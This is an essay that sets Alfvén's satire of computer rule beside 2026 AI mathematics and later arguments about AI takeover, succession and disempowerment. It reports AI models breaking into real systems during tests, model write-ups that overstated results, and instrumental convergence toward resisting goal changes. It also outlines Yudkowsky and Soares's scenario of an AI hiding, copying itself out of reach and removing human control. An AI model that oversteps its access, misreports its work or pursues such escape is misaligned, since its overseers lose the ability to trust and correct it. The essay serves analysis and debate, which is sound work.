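The forecast in "Computer and Mathematician" is specific enough to follow step by step. Mathematicians choose and program problems, computers solve them, and the mathematicians study the solutions and think of new problems to feed in. At first the computers do only routine work, but later they take on harder and more important tasks. The mathematicians grow so dependent on the machines that they often have to queue for them. The computers gradually take the lead, but people remain indispensable "for a long time to come" for formulating the problems, doing part of the coding and interpreting the results.

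The early steps describe what mathematicians of the period had already seen. Meyer-Spasche recounts a 1954 talk by Eduard Stiefel, whose institute in Zürich ran the only computer in Switzerland. Many outsiders wanted to use it and had to write their own programs. Stiefel warned that if a problem needed solving only once, writing the program took several times as long as solving it with pencil and paper.

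The later steps have a close counterpart in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. That means it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

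Of the three human jobs the narrator describes, coding has almost disappeared. Stiefel's users spent longer programming than working on the problem itself, whereas OpenAI's staff mostly wrote one prompt.

People still formulated the problems, at least in the sense that OpenAI chose which ones to give the model. The narrator expects computers to take over this job too, because the managing director's computer begins by evaluating his proposals and ends by making its own. Nothing in the October release tests this prediction, and a model that can solve hard problems may or may not be good at finding ones worth solving.

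Interpretation is more complicated, because it includes deciding whether an answer is right. The narrator treats this as easy. When a hundred accountants race an early computer, the computer finishes first and a check shows that its answer is correct, while the accountants' answer is wrong. In October 2026, however, a machine got a sign wrong.

But machines can now do much of the checking as well. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45 per cent of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. Lean is a language in which a program can verify every step of a proof, so readers can trust a result without following the argument, as long as they check that the statement in the code is the one they care about. Readers of the book never see a proof of the narrator's Sociological Complexity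 Theorem, so they can't check it this way.

A deeper disagreement is about what mathematicians are for. The narrator calls solving the problems "the real work" and says little about understanding the answers. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argue that solutions are only a proxy for understanding. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

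Machines are already taking the lead if the narrator is right about the real work, but on the medallists' view, the October papers leave the main job unfinished until people understand them. AI might well help people understand them too, by explaining its proofs, so the medallists' argument doesn't guarantee mathematicians a permanent role. But if the medallists are right, counting solved problems isn't enough to tell who is leading.

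Mathematicians also disagree about who should get credit for work done with AI. The narrator never raises this question about mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI by late November. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

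The narrator would probably side with Anthropic and compare the declaration's signatories to the ministers who sign each mile of the Government Machine's tape. The comparison would be fair to someone who only adds a name to a machine's proof, but not to a mathematician who chose the problem, worked through the proof and can explain why it is true.

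## Where later arguments about AI takeover and succession agree and differ

Some of the claims that Alfvén's narrator makes earnestly in the satire have since found serious defenders. Four later positions on AI and humanity's future overlap with the book. There is no evidence that Alfvén influenced any of them, and anyone who thinks for long about capable machines could reach similar ideas independently.

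### Four later positions

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom made an influential case for fearing an AI takeover in *Superintelligence* (2014). It builds on two claims from his paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, a machine with a long-term goal has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal and to keep existing, even if it places no value on its own survival.

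Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' summary (2025), the book's central claim is that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how this might happen. In their scenario, the AI avoids suspicion until it has copies of itself running out of people's reach. It builds supply chains and factories that it alone controls, at first by hiring people for small, innocent-looking jobs, and then removes people's ability to interfere. The AI is indifferent to people and does this because living, free humans don't serve its goals and might build a rival.

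In *Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of control that no machine has to plan. People influence the economy, the state and culture partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. Governments have schooled their citizens and given them rights partly because they needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, governments have less reason to do this. The deliberate acts lose force too, because an employer, for example, can replace strikers with software.

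Other writers welcome succession. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), expected machines to learn to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, and saw them as humanity's descendants. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argued that succession is inevitable. He reasoned that nobody governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton counts technologically augmented humans among the possible successors.

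The fourth position is that people and institutions will determine how quickly AI affects the world. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that slower human and organisational change will limit their effects. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want institutions to change, and ask how to make the trials faster.

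### Whether machines must want power

Alfvén's narrator trusts computers because they have never wanted power, since they could always count on electricity and maintenance. Under Bostrom's argument, those needs are a cause for concern, because a machine that needs electricity for its task has a reason to secure the supply, and perhaps to control whoever could cut it off, even if it has nothing like ambition.

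By the last chapter the supercomputers run their own mines and factories, and no revolt could stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to reach much the same position in secret. In the book, people give the computers this control openly and call it a safety measure. Alfvén's account of the handover is therefore closest to that of Kulveit and colleagues, who also describe people handing over control without any machine conspiring to take it.

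Nobody in the book builds a machine with the wrong goal by mistake. Avoiding waste is arguably a mistaken goal if it can count against keeping humanity alive, and Alfvén may well have meant that. But nobody in the story treats it as an error in the computers' design or tries to correct it. The computers also don't deliberately deceive anyone. The nearest thing to a trick is the wiring diagram that the ministers approve without understanding, and human technicians drew that up.

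Recent evidence partly supports Alfvén and partly counts against him. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which don't include a separate incident that British government testers reported.

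So a machine can do harm without any desire for power, and may need only a task and a false belief about where it is. These models were wrong about something basic, however, whereas Alfvén's narrator imagines computers that get the right answer. The incidents provide less evidence about Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast, which concerns much more capable systems, but a model that overrides signs of danger to finish a task is at least a small example of what worries them.

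METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, looked at how much risk such behaviour poses in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It based its guess mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. The tale's narrator trusts computers because of their character, whereas METR relied mainly on limits that may not last.

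None of this proves that capable machines will seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines whether mathematical results about power-seeking support fears of an AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares compare intermediate goals to refuelling, which almost every driver must do whatever the destination, but very few drivers try to seize a refinery. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that some of an AI's desires may never be satisfied, so more resources would always help. That is possible, but it is an extra assumption about what the AI wants. A review in Lawfare also finds their central thesis unproven, saying they haven't settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

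### Taking control back

The ministers in the book sign away their power by mistake and can't get it back. In the less comical scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Firms that profit from AI can then spend the money shaping policy and public opinion, which makes it harder for governments to intervene. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies also has less reason to care what its citizens think.

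Alfvén's book includes some of this competition, since a firm whose customers buy by computer must also sell by computer, but his people mostly give up control because it is convenient. They put up little organised resistance. The narrator says that doctors, teachers and other intellectuals were "awkward and quarrelsome" but easy to eliminate, because there were so few of them. Kapoor and colleagues would find this implausible, because they count regulation, professional norms and political opposition among the things that slow AI's effects. The narrator also calls the advance towards computer-run democracy "inexorable" and says it took the same course in every country. Kapoor and colleagues call this view technological determinism, and attribute it to many AI executives and even to some of the industry's fiercest critics.

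In a separate note, however, Narayanan predicts that AI will take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, while people keep the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise. He thinks this human bottleneck is essential for staying in control, and says that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems in a closed loop, could upset the balance. This is an unexpected agreement with the narrator, who puts the end of the symbiotic age at nearly the same point, when supercomputers begin to reproduce.

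AI had not reached that point by the autumn of 2026. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the problem. Kapoor and colleagues also report that expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had produced.

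People therefore still have the kind of leverage that the book's survivors feared when they worried that computer engineers might strike. But Epoch also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. Alfvén's managing director keeps his job but loses control of his firm because he can't check the computer's figures. People who rely on an AI's account of its own research could lose control in the same way well before the AI can replace them.

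Albania offers a real counterpart to the Government Machine. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI assistant that had been helping people use government services online. He said it would gradually take over decisions on public contracts and free them of corruption, which is close to the narrator's claim that computers are morally superior to politicians. In the book, the machine governs and the ministers have ceremonial roles. Diella, by contrast, began with a ministerial title while Rama kept legal responsibility for it, an arrangement that left people able to take back control.

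Diella did not remove the problem of trusting people either. In December 2025, Albanian prosecutors accused senior officials at the agency that had developed it of rigging tenders. Alfvén's tale has a similar problem, as its administrators fight over who controls the central computers.

The later positions differ most from the book on whether the loss of control would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to be effectively irreversible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Alfvén doesn't assume this, since the Great Disaster in his book gives the survivors a second chance, though they use it to build a system that no longer needs them.

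The book is closest to the gradual disempowerment argument on how people lose control, and to Narayanan on when regaining it becomes much harder. It offers little help with preventing the loss. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Alfvén's clearest example of resilience is the Mars base.

### People whose work is no longer needed

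Economists compared workers to horses well before the current debate. Wassily Leontief feared that technology would do to people what it had done to horses, and in 1982, when American unemployment topped 10 per cent, the warning seemed to be coming true. Bostrom uses the same history in *Superintelligence*. Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* quotes the passage, which says the number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, with many sold to meatpackers.

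Critics reply that Leontief was wrong about people. As *Learning (more) from horse employment history* acknowledges, unemployment has generally stayed far below its 1982 peak, and median real wages haven't fallen. The essay also shows that technology was good for horses for a long time. A horse could pull 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, but cheaper transport led people to send more goods. When the Liverpool to Manchester railway opened, the number of daily coaches between the cities fell from 29 to one within about three years. But horses still carried goods and passengers to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

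Then engines improved until they could do almost everything a horse did. The essay says American horse numbers had fallen 70 per cent by 1950 and 85 per cent by 1960, a slower decline than Bostrom's figures imply. In a Hoover Institution interview, Matthew Lowenstein noted that people had relied on horses for nearly 6,000 years. A long record of surviving new inventions therefore doesn't guarantee surviving the next one. Similarly, Alfvén's workers retrain for new jobs, but computers eventually learn those too.

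The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues argued in 2015 that comparative advantage would probably keep most workers useful. Under this principle, people should do whatever they are least bad at, even if machines are better at everything. The essay tests this with a horse that can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles in a day (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile) and a tractor that can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse hauls 5 fewer ton-miles and the tractor hauls 10 fewer, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If a farmer has 3 acres to plough, letting the horse do one of them frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. But if that haulage earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer does better without the horse.

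For people, the question is whether their work will earn enough to live on. Under the essay, its author sketches a model in which people with equipment produce A_h·L^α·K_h^(1−α) and automated machinery produces A_r·K_r, where L is labour, K_h and K_r are capital, and A_h and A_r are the productivity of each method. Investors put their capital wherever it earns most, so they spend less on equipment for people as automation improves. Wages then fall unless A_h grows at least 1−α times as fast as A_r. With the usual value of one third for 1−α and automation improving by 10 per cent a year, A_h must grow by about 3.3 per cent a year to keep wages steady. If it grows by only 2 per cent, wages fall by about 2 per cent a year. The model shows that comparative advantage can't rule out such a fall, though not that one will happen.

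AI has improved rapidly at some kinds of paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Freelance projects start with a brief and end with a finished product, so the index leaves out much of what people do in ordinary jobs, including most of the work that Narayanan expects them to keep. Even so, an increase this large in about a year makes it harder to treat the horse comparison as a failed prediction.

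People can protect themselves in ways that horses never could, by owning shares, voting and demanding a basic income. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, lists strong property rights among the conditions for his discussion of cheap machine workers. Under such rights, people with capital could live well without wages. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might work for a while and call the result relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence over the economy. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford even necessities. Alfvén's last chapter falls between the two, with people living in luxury while supercomputers work out whether to keep providing it. Here too, the book is closest to gradual disempowerment, but Alfvén doesn't say who owns the factories by then, so his people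 have no property to rely on.

Goodwill is the remaining reason computers might keep people, and the narrator expects it because people kept some horses. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer almost exactly this argument. They say the remaining horses survived because they were still useful or because somebody loved them. They argue that people couldn't stay useful to a superintelligence, so their survival would depend on whether it cared about them. They doubt that a little human-like feeling would be enough. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they warn that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time isn't necessarily 95 per cent nice.

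Horses were treated slightly better than either side suggests. According to the horse essay, many farmers kept their old animals out of affection after buying machines. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, only about 6 per cent went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. Presumably many of the others died of old age and were not replaced. The narrator asks whether computers will reduce human numbers quickly or gradually. A decline like that of the horses would be gradual, but it would still mean the end of most of humanity.

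### Whether succession would be good

The narrator would happily accept Moravec's and Sutton's reasons for welcoming successors. Moravec thought people could take pride in machines that carried on human culture, as parents do in children who outgrow them. The machines would support people for a time, and humanity would eventually "silently fade away". He also hoped people could join the machines by transferring their minds into computers.

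Sutton tells Patel that the universe has gone from dust to stars, then to planets, then to life, and that life is now producing designed beings. He says designers can understand what they make and improve it, while living things copy themselves without understanding how they work. He wants people to be proud of their part in this, and in the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he recommends courage and "a sense of adventure". The history of the world told by Alfvén's narrator has almost the same stages, though Alfvén seems to have meant it as a joke.

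The resemblance doesn't refute Sutton, since a parody can resemble a good argument. But he still needs to explain why a later stage is a better one. His argument for inevitability doesn't do this, because an inevitable event can be a disaster. Its last step, that the most intelligent gain power, is also weak. Intelligent people don't reliably end up in charge, and one of the narrator's theories about the big cities is that stupid people ran them. Sutton does say this happens "over time", and a superintelligence may differ from a person far more than people differ from each other. But the law, ownership and physical control of computers could also affect who gains power, as Kapoor and colleagues would point out.

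Patel accepts all four steps but still objects to the optimism. He says that Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily hand them the future just because they were family. He adds that anyone in tsarist Russia who wanted change should have asked what kind of change before supporting a revolution. He suggests treating AI as parents treat children, by giving it good values without planning its whole life. Sutton doubts that there are universal values to teach, and thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. But he also wants change to be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with his belief that succession will come whether or not people agree to it.

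Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any goal can go with great intelligence, so humanity's successors might be brilliant and still spend eternity on something worthless. Some AI enthusiasts would call it prejudice to prefer humans. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this charge of "speciesism" in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. They say they share many of the enthusiasts' hopes, but that rushing to build superintelligence would ruin those hopes as well as kill people alive now.

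In a talk reported by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Sutton said that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. The narrator makes a similar complaint, that people used to "manufacture" computers when they needed them and "scrap" them when they didn't. But Alfvén has the narrator go on to judge people by their usefulness in the same way, which is presumably also wrong if it was wrong to treat computers like that.

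Sutton and the narrator differ on politics. According to NUS News, Sutton thinks many calls for AI safety are really calls for centralised control, and he prefers cooperation among many independent parties. Despite the Great Disaster, the narrator admires a society run centrally by a computer network.

The narrator is still closest to Moravec and Sutton on this question, but most readers come away from the book closer to the two men's critics. The book lacks Moravec's and Sutton's hope that people might become part of what comes next. The narrator mentions drugs and surgery to improve the brain but dismisses them because nerves are too slow to compete. The narrator also never establishes that computers can enjoy anything, and the book's debate about whether they have souls simply dies down. The closing promise of greater happiness than ever before would mean little if the people were gone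 and the computers felt nothing.
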